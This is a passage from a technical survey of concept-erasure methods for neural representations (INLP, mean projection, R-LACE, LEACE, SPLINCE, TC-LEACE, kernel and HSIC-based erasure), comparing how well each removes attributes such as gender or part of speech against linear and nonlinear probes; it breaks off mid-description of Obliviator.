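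INLP relies on right angles, and a change of coordinates that stretches or slants the space doesn't preserve them. Jin and colleagues tested this in a space of eight dimensions with a target that depends on two. In ordinary coordinates, removing one direction at a time took two rounds. In stretched coordinates it took eight rounds, which removed the whole space, in all 50 trials at each of four strengths of stretching. They also prove that the sequence of removals stays the same if the definition of a right angle changes along with the coordinates. One way to do this is to measure angles using the covariance of the data, and the loop then stopped after two rounds every time. They argue that the number of rounds is meaningless until someone has chosen a geometry, but they don't claim that covariance is the correct geometry for meaning.

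Some researchers have nevertheless used the count as a measure of size. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained and removed linear probes in video models. They concluded that distinguishing physically possible events from impossible ones requires about 20 features, and that the direction of motion requires 40 to 50. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trained successive perpendicular probes on a physics concept and estimated that it had only two or three dominant directions.

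Jin and colleagues tested Joseph and colleagues' published settings on artificial data in which the target was an angle and removing two directions was enough to hide it. With unmixed features, all 20 runs stopped after one round, which removes two directions. With $a = 1$, every run continued past the first round, averaging 5.75 rounds out of a maximum of eight. Each round was supposed to find two new directions, but the space had only four dimensions. The loop could continue after altering the whole space because it multiplied successive projections without making each new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

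Joseph and colleagues have separate evidence that motion direction is encoded across multiple probe directions. Changing the representation along one of them left errors above 80° in the decoded direction of motion, while changing it along all of them brought the error below 0.5°. This evidence doesn't depend on the count, and Jin and colleagues accept it as a finding about the coordinates the model uses.

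Sampling error can also add rounds of projection. In another of their tests, the data had 1,024 independent features and the label depended only on the first. After a single projection estimated from 100 examples, a newly trained attacker still reached an AUC of 0.881. With 8,000 examples, the AUC fell to 0.572. The defender with 100 examples had estimated the one relevant direction inaccurately, but an analyst could easily have read the result as a sign that many more directions carried the label.

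A low count of removed directions is easier to interpret than a high one. If the second classifier fails, removing one direction was enough to defeat that kind of classifier. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) relies on this to conclude that word vectors store the sound-based choice between "a" and "an" in a single direction. A high count gives only an upper limit, since removing fewer directions might have been enough if they had been chosen better.

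The same caution applies to the dozens to hundreds of gender directions that Ravfogel and colleagues reported. They labelled each word by its position along one direction, from "she" to "he", and the other directions predict gender because they correlate with that one. If a defender deletes only the "he" and "she" direction, a new classifier can use these correlations. But the number of rounds it took to remove them doesn't measure redundancy, and it can't be used to predict which side should win a contest over gender.

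### Later rounds as random projections

If one well-chosen direction can be enough, many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple replacement called *mean projection*, which projects out the difference between the two classes' average vectors. In the example above, this difference lies along $(1,0)$, the direction that works. On the GloVe vectors, a single mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%.

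An SVM is a poor way to choose which direction to remove because its boundary depends mainly on the points closest to the other class. Most of each class may lie elsewhere and still be easy to separate after the projection. Class averages use every point, though a few extreme points can skew them. *LEACE* gives a one-step solution that changes the data as little as possible.

The extra rounds seemed at first to improve the vectors. On SimLex-999, a test that compares word vectors with human ratings of how similar two words are, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, but only to 0.385 after a single mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues found the INLP gain surprising and suggested that the vectors might contain a large gender component that plays no part in human judgements of similarity.

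Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender signal had almost gone. They then replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions and repeated this 500 times:

| Projections | Average SimLex-999 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| 35 random | 0.447 |
| One mean projection, then 34 random | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random | 0.486 |
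| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

Removing random directions reproduced nearly all of the improvement, so it came mainly from reducing the number of dimensions and less from removing gender. Tests for stereotyped associations gave similar results. A mean projection followed by random projections lowered most of the bias scores about as much as INLP did, but random projections alone tended to raise them slightly. The first projection therefore had to be targeted, but random ones could replace the rest, plausibly because a classifier trained after the linear signal is gone can fit only chance patterns in the sample, which point in no particular direction.

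The extra rounds also disturbed the rest of the space. For 40 randomly chosen words, INLP replaced 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours, while mean projection replaced 8. Nor did the extra rounds help against a nonlinear attacker. A network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after one mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP.

Removing too much is a particular problem when researchers use INLP to find out what a model relies on. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that deletes a property, such as a word's part of speech, and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the model presumably used the property. That conclusion doesn't follow if the deletion also removed other information the model needed.

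Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on BERT, whose word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any deletion. INLP used 779 directions to remove grammatical dependency relations, which have 41 classes. Accuracy fell to 8.7%, but deleting 779 random directions lowered it to 4.7%. The vectors have only 768 entries, so INLP's directions must have overlapped, and the random ones probably removed more dimensions in total. Both deletions left BERT barely able to predict words, so the comparison can't show whether it had used dependency relations. Mean projection needed only 41 directions. It lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0%, which is much better evidence that dependency relations mattered.

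INLP did pass this check for a simpler property. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted 240 directions to remove 12 broad parts of speech, accuracy fell to 73.0%, compared with 90.2% for random directions. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compared INLP with *LEACE* on a language model's activations. In two tests, fresh linear classifiers reached 66.9% and 75.2% balanced accuracy after INLP deleted 20 directions, and 66.3% and 73.0% after *LEACE* deleted one. Neither method lowered accuracy to 50% on new data, so INLP's 19 extra directions didn't make up for errors in estimating the first.

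### Deleting the task along with the concept

The most serious objection to INLP concerns its first step, training a probe to predict the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the probe may use features of the main task even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. When it does, INLP's projection also removes information about the main task.

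Suppose a developer wants a classifier to predict people's professions but wants to hide their gender. Each representation has two numbers. The sign of the first gives the profession and the sign of the second gives the gender. Four kinds of people are equally common: women at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). Deleting the second number would hide gender completely without removing any information about profession.

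An SVM trained to predict gender learns a different direction. With the second number alone, the nearest points lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With the direction (1, 1), all four points lie at a distance of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Because an SVM maximizes the distance to the nearest points, it gives profession as much weight as gender, although this adds nothing to its accuracy. This happens because profession and gender have matching signs among the people closest to the boundary, even though they are unrelated in the group as a whole.

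Projecting out (1, 1) sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, so no classifier can now tell these two people apart, even though they have different professions. The others move to (−2, 2) and (2, −2). Classifiers can still predict both profession and gender with 75% accuracy, using the same remaining direction. The second round removes that direction, leaving no information about either attribute.

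Mean projection would have solved this case, because the average woman and the average man differ only in the second number. It would help less if women and men tended to have different professions, because the averages would then differ in the first number too, and the projection would remove some of the information needed for the task.

Kumar and colleagues also show that the first projection can make a fair classifier unfair. After the step above, the first number is half the difference between the original two, so a classifier that relied only on profession now relies partly on gender. To test this on real text, they trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP. A harmless removal method should not have changed their accuracy.

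In one test, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to be removed was the presence of negation words. INLP lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the task and concept labels were correlated in the data used for removal. Under the same condition, accuracy fell below 60% on two Twitter datasets where the concepts were gender and race. INLP removed the task features faster when the correlation was stronger. By the reasoning in *Amnesic Probing*, each drop would have been evidence that the classifier had used the concept.

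Stopping as soon as task accuracy falls is not a reliable remedy, because the classifier may by then rely on the concept more than it did originally. Kumar and colleagues made artificial texts in which they could change the concept directly and measure the effect on the classifier's predictions. When task and concept labels agreed in 80% of examples, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the moment accuracy began to fall, which was more than in the original classifier.

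These tests are harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the frozen classifiers couldn't adjust to the projected vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer, which can undo some of the mixing but can't bring back deleted features. They also train each gender classifier within a single profession, which helps because profession then can't serve as a clue to gender. Kumar and colleagues build their own clean reference probes in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues took both precautions in the tweet experiment, but sentiment accuracy still fell by 15 to 17 points in the two most unbalanced settings.

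## Linear erasure as a game and its closed-form solution

INLP deletes the direction that best predicts the concept, but deleting a different direction may hinder the next attacker more. A defender can instead choose the projection after which the best retrained classifier performs worst. This makes erasure a game between a projection and a predictor. For linear predictors, the game has an exact solution that can be computed in one step, but the guarantee holds only for those predictors and for the data used to compute the solution.

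### The R-LACE game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, introduced the game together with a method for playing it, R-LACE. The defender picks a projection $P$ from $\mathcal P_k$, the set of orthogonal projections that delete $k$ dimensions. The attacker sees only the projected vectors $Px_n$ and picks weights $\theta$ to predict the labels $y_n$. With $\ell$ for the prediction loss, the defender wants

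$$\max_{P \in \mathcal P_k}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big).$$

The attacker moves last here, as in a real test. Ravfogel and colleagues write the two operations in the opposite order, but the value is the same whenever some projection in the set erases the concept completely.

The loss determines whether the game has an exact solution. If the attacker predicts a number and is scored by squared error, the defender's best move on centred data is to project out $X^\top y$, the direction of covariance between the features and the label. The attacker can then do no better than predict the average every time. INLP would instead project out $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, the direction of the best regression, which also corrects for correlations among the features. In the S and N example with $a=1$, the two directions are $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$, and only projecting out the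 first erases the label in one step.

Rayleigh quotient losses also have a closed-form solution. In one such game, the attacker chooses unit-norm weights and is scored by the covariance between its prediction and the label. The defender removes the top $k$ eigenvectors of $X^\top y y^\top X$, and INLP gives the same solution.

For logistic regression and support vector machines, Ravfogel and colleagues found no closed form. One obstacle is that the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so gradient steps leave the permitted set. R-LACE enlarges the set to the *Fantope*, which contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm alternates a gradient step that lowers the loss over $\theta$ with one that raises it over $P$, then moves $P$ to the nearest point of the Fantope. The logistic loss is convex in both $\theta$ and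 $P$, so the defender is maximising a convex function and the steps may miss the best projection. Ravfogel and colleagues instead describe the relaxed game as convex–concave, a kind that is usually easy to solve.

On BERT vectors of short biographies, a linear classifier identified gender with 99.3% accuracy. After R-LACE deleted one direction, accuracy fell to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. INLP needed to delete about 100 directions. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.1% to 78.9% with R-LACE and to 71.9% with INLP. On GloVe word vectors, R-LACE and mean projection each needed to delete only one direction, but nonlinear classifiers still identified gender from the projected vectors with more than 90% accuracy.

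Ravfogel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with a gradient-reversal adversary. The adversary's accuracy ended near chance, but newly trained classifiers identified gender with 99% accuracy. They also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of face photographs. Erasing "glasses" drew something like sunglasses on every face, which defeats a classifier as effectively as removing the glasses would.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) connects INLP and R-LACE. If each INLP round takes a small gradient step instead of making a full deletion, the fitting and editing steps become the two sides of the R-LACE game.

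### When every linear attacker fails

*LEACE* replaces the search for a good projection with an exact condition. For a representation $X$ and a class label $Z$, the following are equivalent:

1. No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
2. Every class has the same average representation.
3. Every feature has zero covariance with every class indicator (a number that is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everyone else).

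Equal class averages imply guardedness when the loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss of any linear predictor $\eta(x) = b + Ax$ over class $i$ is at least the loss of its average prediction, $b + A\,\mathbb E[X \mid Z=i]$. If every class average equals $\mathbb E[X]$, this average prediction is $b + A\,\mathbb E[X]$ for every class, so the predictor does no better than always guessing that vector.

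The converse needs only logistic regression's loss. The best constant guess gives each class $i$ a probability equal to its frequency $p_i$. If no linear predictor beats it, a small change to the weights $A$ can't lower the loss, so the slope at $A=0$ must be zero. For the weights of class $i$ the slope is

$$\mathbb E\big[(p_i - \mathbf 1[Z=i])\,X\big] = p_i\big(\mathbb E[X] - \mathbb E[X \mid Z=i]\big),$$

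which vanishes only when the class has the same average as everyone. If the averages differ, a single small training step already gives the attacker an advantage. The third condition follows from the second because the covariance of feature $j$ with the indicator for class $i$ is $p_i(\mathbb E[X_j \mid Z=i] - \mathbb E[X_j])$.

A map $x \mapsto Px + b$ changes the matrix of covariances between features and class indicators from $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to $P\Sigma_{XZ}$. By the theorem, the map therefore guards the concept exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Mean projection and replacing every vector with zero both meet this condition.

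### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

Among all the maps that satisfy the condition, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the data least, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb E[X]),\qquad W = \big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the features, a superscript plus marks a pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse when one exists), and $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The computation has four steps:

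1. Subtract the overall mean from $x$ and multiply by $W$. This *whitens* the data, so that every direction has variance one and different coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Use $\Pi$ to pick out the part of the whitened vector that lies in the directions correlated with the label. For a label with two values there is one such direction.
3. Multiply by $W^{+}$ to return that part to the original coordinates.
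4. Subtract it from $x$.

After whitening, two directions are perpendicular exactly when the data's coordinates along them are uncorrelated, so the orthogonal projection removes the variation correlated with the label's direction and leaves the rest. Each resulting feature is the closest approximation to the original feature that has zero covariance with the label. Because this holds for each feature separately, LEACE makes the smallest edit under every distance that comes from an inner product, not just Euclidean distance.

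In the S and N example, the features are $(S+aN,\,N)$ and the label is the sign of $S$. The label has covariance only with the first feature, so $\Sigma_{XZ}$ points along $(1,0)$. The inverse covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -a \\ -a & 1+a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a single direction $v = (1,0)^\top$, the part that LEACE subtracts works out as $v\,(v^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}x)/(v^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} v)$. The denominator is 1 and $v^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}x = x_1 - a x_2 = S$, so LEACE subtracts $(S, 0)$ and returns

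$$(aN,\;N).$$

This removes $S$ and keeps $N$ in one step, whatever the value of $a$. LEACE measures $S$ with the weights $(1,-a)$, which INLP's classifier also finds, but subtracts it along $(1,0)$, the direction in which the class averages differ. A projection that measures and subtracts along different directions is called *oblique*. INLP uses $(1,-a)$ for both steps. Mean projection, which uses $(1,0)$ for both, also erases the label but discards the $aN$ in the first feature, so its mean squared change is $1+a^2$ instead of 1.

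After the edit, both classes average $(0,0)$, so by the theorem, a linear attacker gains nothing. Applying LEACE again would change nothing because no covariance is left to remove, so the contest has converged. Nonlinear attackers also fail in this example because $N$ is independent of $S$. This does not hold in general, because classes with equal averages can still differ in spread or shape.

On BERT representations of biographies, *LEACE* reports that its method was the only one to reduce a gender classifier to chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

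### Keeping what the task needs

The smallest edit isn't necessarily the least harmful, because LEACE takes no account of which features the main task uses. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version), finds the smallest edit that satisfies

$$P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY},$$

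where $Y$ is the task label. The edit removes all covariance with the attribute and leaves covariance with the task exactly as it was. The solution is $P = W^{+}V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top W$. The columns of $U$ span the whitened directions perpendicular to the attribute's. Those of $V$ span the task's directions and everything perpendicular to both. Setting $V = U$ gives LEACE again. No solution exists if the task and the attribute covary with the features along the same direction.

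In the S and N example, LEACE and SPLINCE are identical if the task depends only on the sign of $N$, because LEACE already keeps all of $N$. They differ when the task and attribute are correlated, as profession and gender are. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than LEACE on biographies and on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes.

They also prove that this benefit has a limit. LEACE and SPLINCE send the same directions to zero, so an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. If a developer refits the final linear classifier without regularization, the classifier's predictions are the same after either method. SPLINCE therefore helps when the last layer stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model, or when the refit penalizes large weights.

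### Small samples and changed data

The theorem concerns the true class averages, which a defender can only estimate. The small-sample leak that Jin and colleagues found with a single projection on artificial data also appeared with LEACE on real features from a video model, where the concept was whether a hand was touching an object. On one dataset, the fresh attacker's AUC fell from 0.876 when LEACE was fitted on 100 examples to 0.647 with 6,000. On another, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000.

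He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate how much remains. Suppose the defender fits LEACE on $n$ examples with $d$ features, and a share $p$ of the examples have the attribute. In whitened coordinates, each entry of the estimated difference between the two averages has an error variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$. LEACE removes the estimated direction, and the errors at right angles to it remain, so the squared distance between the true averages is still roughly

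$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

This doesn't depend on how strong the original signal was, as long as it was well above the noise. With 768 features and 10,000 balanced examples, a linear attacker who knew the leftover direction would reach an AUC of about 0.65. A real attacker has to estimate that direction too and usually does worse.

A defender can easily overlook this leak because a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction when it is trained and tested on the same examples used to fit LEACE, even if new examples reveal the attribute.

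More data doesn't help if the data later change. With $a=1$, LEACE learns to replace $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(x_2, x_2)$, because the second feature was unrelated to $S$. If this feature becomes $N + S/2$ in later data, the edit copies part of $S$ into both outputs, and an attacker who uses their sign predicts the label correctly about 65% of the time.

### Scrubbing every layer

After a concept is erased at one layer of a network, later layers may recover it and write it back in linear form, because they are nonlinear and can use differences that a linear probe can't. *LEACE* addresses this with *concept scrubbing*, which erases the concept at every layer. The algorithm works through the network in order: it fits LEACE on the first layer's activations, applies it, runs the edited activations through the next layer, and fits again. Fitting all the erasers on the original model wouldn't work reliably,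 because each edit shifts the data that later erasers receive.

INLP is too destructive for this. To remove part-of-speech information from a single BERT layer, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE deleted 17. However, LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen vectors, and at some layers the activations grew until the computation failed. The fix was to mix LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal projection that also satisfies $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, using just enough of it to return the total variance to its original level. Any such mixture still satisfies the condition.

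The main experiment scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about four million to test the result. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Random erasure deletes the same number of dimensions, chosen at random. SAL (spectral attribute removal) extends mean projection to several classes and doesn't whiten. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

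| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
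| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance by damaging other features. LEACE may exaggerate it too. Three of the Pythia models ended up predicting worse than a predictor that ignores context, which losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't cause. Part of the damage probably comes from giving every layer inputs unlike those it was trained on.

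Scrubbing also lets each layer use nonlinear traces of the concept before the next eraser is applied. *LEACE* proposes building the erasers into training, but leaves open whether the model would then learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

### Multiclass predictors on guarded features

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a linear classifier trained on guarded features can reveal the concept through its predictions if it has more than two classes, contrary to what developers often assume.

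Suppose that women are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and men at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, all four equally common. Both genders average $(0,0)$, so gender is linearly guarded. Suppose also that a four-class classifier has weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Each point gets its highest score from the class for its own quadrant, so the predicted class reveals gender: the first and third classes contain only women, and the other two only men. The four scores are linear in the features, so gender stays linearly guarded in them, but picking the largest score is a nonlinear step that leaks gender. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that such a classifier exists whenever straight boundaries divide the data into regions that each contain a single value of the concept, but they don't show that ordinary training would find it.

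With two classes, they prove that the predictions are safe if the features are guarded against attackers who state one of two fixed probabilities. A two-way linear classifier reveals only which side of a boundary a point is on, so an attacker who guesses one gender for each side is using a linear classifier on the guarded features, and guardedness already rules that out. LEACE doesn't provide the guardedness this proof requires, as the earlier layout with A at $\pm1$ and B at $\pm3$ shows.

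### Leaks within task groups

In the BERT experiment, LEACE reduced the true-positive-rate gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the guarded vectors raised it to 0.158. This is consistent with linear guardedness, which requires women and men to have the same average vector across the whole population, but not within each profession.

He and colleagues prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. They consider a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, the task $Y$. The sensitive attribute $Z$ is whether the X-ray shows a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Tubes are common in patients with a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone reveals some information about $Z$, and the hospital accepts this leakage. *Conditional leakage* is what the vectors reveal about $Z$ among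 patients with the same diagnosis.

The proof is short. Suppose there is no linear conditional leakage, so that within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube have the same average vector: $\mu_1$ for a collapsed lung and $\mu_0$ otherwise. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares with a collapsed lung among patients with and without a tube. The averages of the two tube groups then differ by

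$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Global guardedness requires this to be zero. If diagnosis and tube are associated, then $\pi_1 \ne \pi_0$, so $\mu_1 = \mu_0$ and the linear signal for the diagnosis is gone. To keep that signal, a hospital must give up one kind of guardedness.

If $\pi_1 = 0.8$, $\pi_0 = 0.2$, and a diagnostic score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, then patients with a tube average 0.8 and patients without one average 0.2. An eraser could make these averages equal by lowering every tube patient's score by 0.6. Within each diagnosis, a low score would then indicate a tube. The diagnosis would also become harder, because patients with a collapsed lung and a tube would average 0.4, much closer to the average of 0 for patients with neither.

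He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, in which 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Their remedy, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), computes the covariance between features and attribute separately within each diagnosis and removes both directions with one LEACE-style map. It requires the diagnosis and attribute labels only when fitting the map.

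| AUC on new patients | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding the tube within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

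The LEACE vectors would have passed an ordinary audit, because an attacker without the diagnosis reached an AUC of only 0.804, below the 0.886 from predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still distinguish patients with a tube from those without one.

TC-LEACE restored most of the lost accuracy for linear users, but it didn't make the vectors more private on new patients. Estimation error hid part of its advantage, because few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung. When the eraser's fitting data included the vectors the attacker targeted, logistic regression within the two diagnoses scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. A neural network still averaged 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

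SPLINCE faces the same conflict. It keeps the task signal and enforces global guardedness, so it must leak tube status within a diagnosis. Another published defense increased the leakage within a diagnosis. It subtracts from each vector the part predicted by that patient's own tube status, so the size of the shift depends on the secret. A neural network then predicted tube status within a diagnosis with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.877 on the unedited vectors.

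On 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, mostly to nonlinear attackers. TC-LEACE had a clear advantage for linear users only where task and attribute were strongly associated. Over all pairs, the advantage wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

A stronger global eraser would not resolve the conflict. He et al. prove that if the released vectors are fully independent of the attribute but still carry information about a task associated with it, they must reveal something about the attribute within a task group. Leakage is also possible when the task and attribute are not associated. Suppose $Y$ and $Z$ are separate coin tosses and the release shows only whether they match. The release alone gives no clue to $Z$, but anyone who also knows $Y$ can work out $Z$ exactly.

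## Erasing a concept against nonlinear attackers

Suppose a representation is a single number, and a concept divides the examples into two equally common classes. The number is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its variance is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Because the means are equal, the concept is linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing. But numbers far from zero usually come from the second class. An attacker who guesses the second class whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.36 is right about 66% of the time.

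To stop a nonlinear attacker, a defender has to remove differences in the spread and shape of the classes as well as in their averages. Recent methods come close to complete removal on real data, but no one has proved that their training removes everything. If the concept is correlated with a task, complete removal also limits how accurate predictions for that task can be, whatever method is used.

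### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

A defender can turn the nonlinear problem into a linear one by adding features. In the example, $x^2$ averages 1 in the first class and 4 in the second, so a linear eraser that receives $x^2$ as an extra feature can remove the difference. A *kernel* supplies many such features at once. It is a function $\kappa(x, x')$ that measures the similarity of two vectors as the dot product of their feature vectors. For two-dimensional vectors, the kernel $(\gamma\, x\cdot x' + \alpha)^2$ corresponds to six features. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, corresponds to infinitely many.

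Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, moved the R-LACE game into this feature space. The projection and the predictor use the data only through dot products, which a kernel can replace. Solving the game exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated each kernel with 1,024 features and played the ordinary linear game on those. The resulting projection is in feature space, but users need vectors in the original space, so they trained a separate network to produce vectors whose features match the projected ones and have no component along the deleted direction.

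They tested the method by erasing gender from GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, every kernel attacker had over 99% accuracy. The table shows the attackers' accuracy after erasure, averaged over several settings of the defender's kernel.

| Defender's kernel | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Same type of kernel, different settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
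| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Equal mix of all kernels | 49% | 49% | 97% |

The defense worked reasonably well against the attacker it was built for, but an attacker could defeat it by changing the settings of a polynomial kernel. No kernel or mixture of kernels did much to stop the small network from recovering gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had hoped to find one feature space that held all the gender information, but concluded that none of those they tried did.

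Guarding one kernel's features against linear attackers does not stop nonlinear attackers on the same features or linear attackers on other features. For example, let class A take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and let class B be 0 half the time and $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ a quarter of the time each. Both classes have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so a linear attacker with the features $x$ and $x^2$ learns nothing. But $(x^2-1)^2$ is 0 for every member of A and 1 for every member of B. An attacker can compute it as a nonlinear function of the guarded feature $x^2$, or as a linear function of $x^2$ and $x^4$, which a degree-4 kernel provides.

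### The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion

Instead of choosing a set of features in advance, a defender can ask whether any smooth function of the representation still varies with the concept. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures this. Take a function $f$ of the representation $X$ and a function $g$ of the concept $Z$, each from the function space of a kernel and each with norm one, and find the pair with the largest covariance between $f(X)$ and $g(Z)$. Then find the best pair perpendicular to the first, and so on. If the covariances are $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, then

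$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$

The limit on the norm keeps the functions smooth. Without it, a function with a sharp spike at each data point could seem to covary with any label.

With $n$ examples, the usual estimate is $\frac{1}{n^2}\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$. The matrix $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of representations, $L$ holds the similarity of every pair of concept labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. The estimate is large when examples with similar representations tend to share a label.

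The meaning of a zero HSIC depends on the kernels. With linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between features and labels, so a value of zero guarantees only linear guardedness. In the opening example, $x$ has no covariance with membership of the second class, but $x^2$ has a covariance of $\tfrac14(4-1) = 0.75$, so a kernel with $x^2$ as its only feature gives an HSIC of about 0.56. *Characteristic* kernels, which include the Gaussian, can detect any kind of dependence, so with them HSIC is zero only if $X$ and $Z$ are statistically independent, which is the strictest form of guardedness.

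A small positive HSIC is harder to interpret because, as Simai and colleagues prove, multiplying a representation by a number close to zero pushes HSIC towards zero without removing any information. An encoder could exploit this, as it can against a trained adversary, so defenders rescale the vectors before measuring. They also approximate the Gaussian kernel with between 1,500 and about 16,000 random features, because the full matrices take too much memory. No finite set of features is characteristic for continuous data, so even an exact zero in this approximation would rule out only the dependence that those features can express.

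### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, write erasure as a nested problem:

$$\min_{e}\;\max_{f,\,g}\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(e(X)),\, g(Z)\big).$$

For any encoder $e$, the attacker picks the functions $f$ and $g$ that reveal the most about the concept, and the defender wants an encoder for which even those functions reveal nothing. Kernelized erasure edits features in a fixed kernel's feature space, then looks for vectors whose features match the edited ones. Here the defender must instead find vectors that don't reveal the concept even after the attacker applies a feature map to them. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) replaces the attacker's search for $f$ and $g$ with a formula, so the defender doesn't have to train an adversary that might fail to keep up with the encoder.

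An encoder that maps everything to the same point would solve this problem perfectly, so Obliviator also rewards the encoder for keeping other information. It alternates between two steps. In round $i$, with $X_i$ as the current input, these are:

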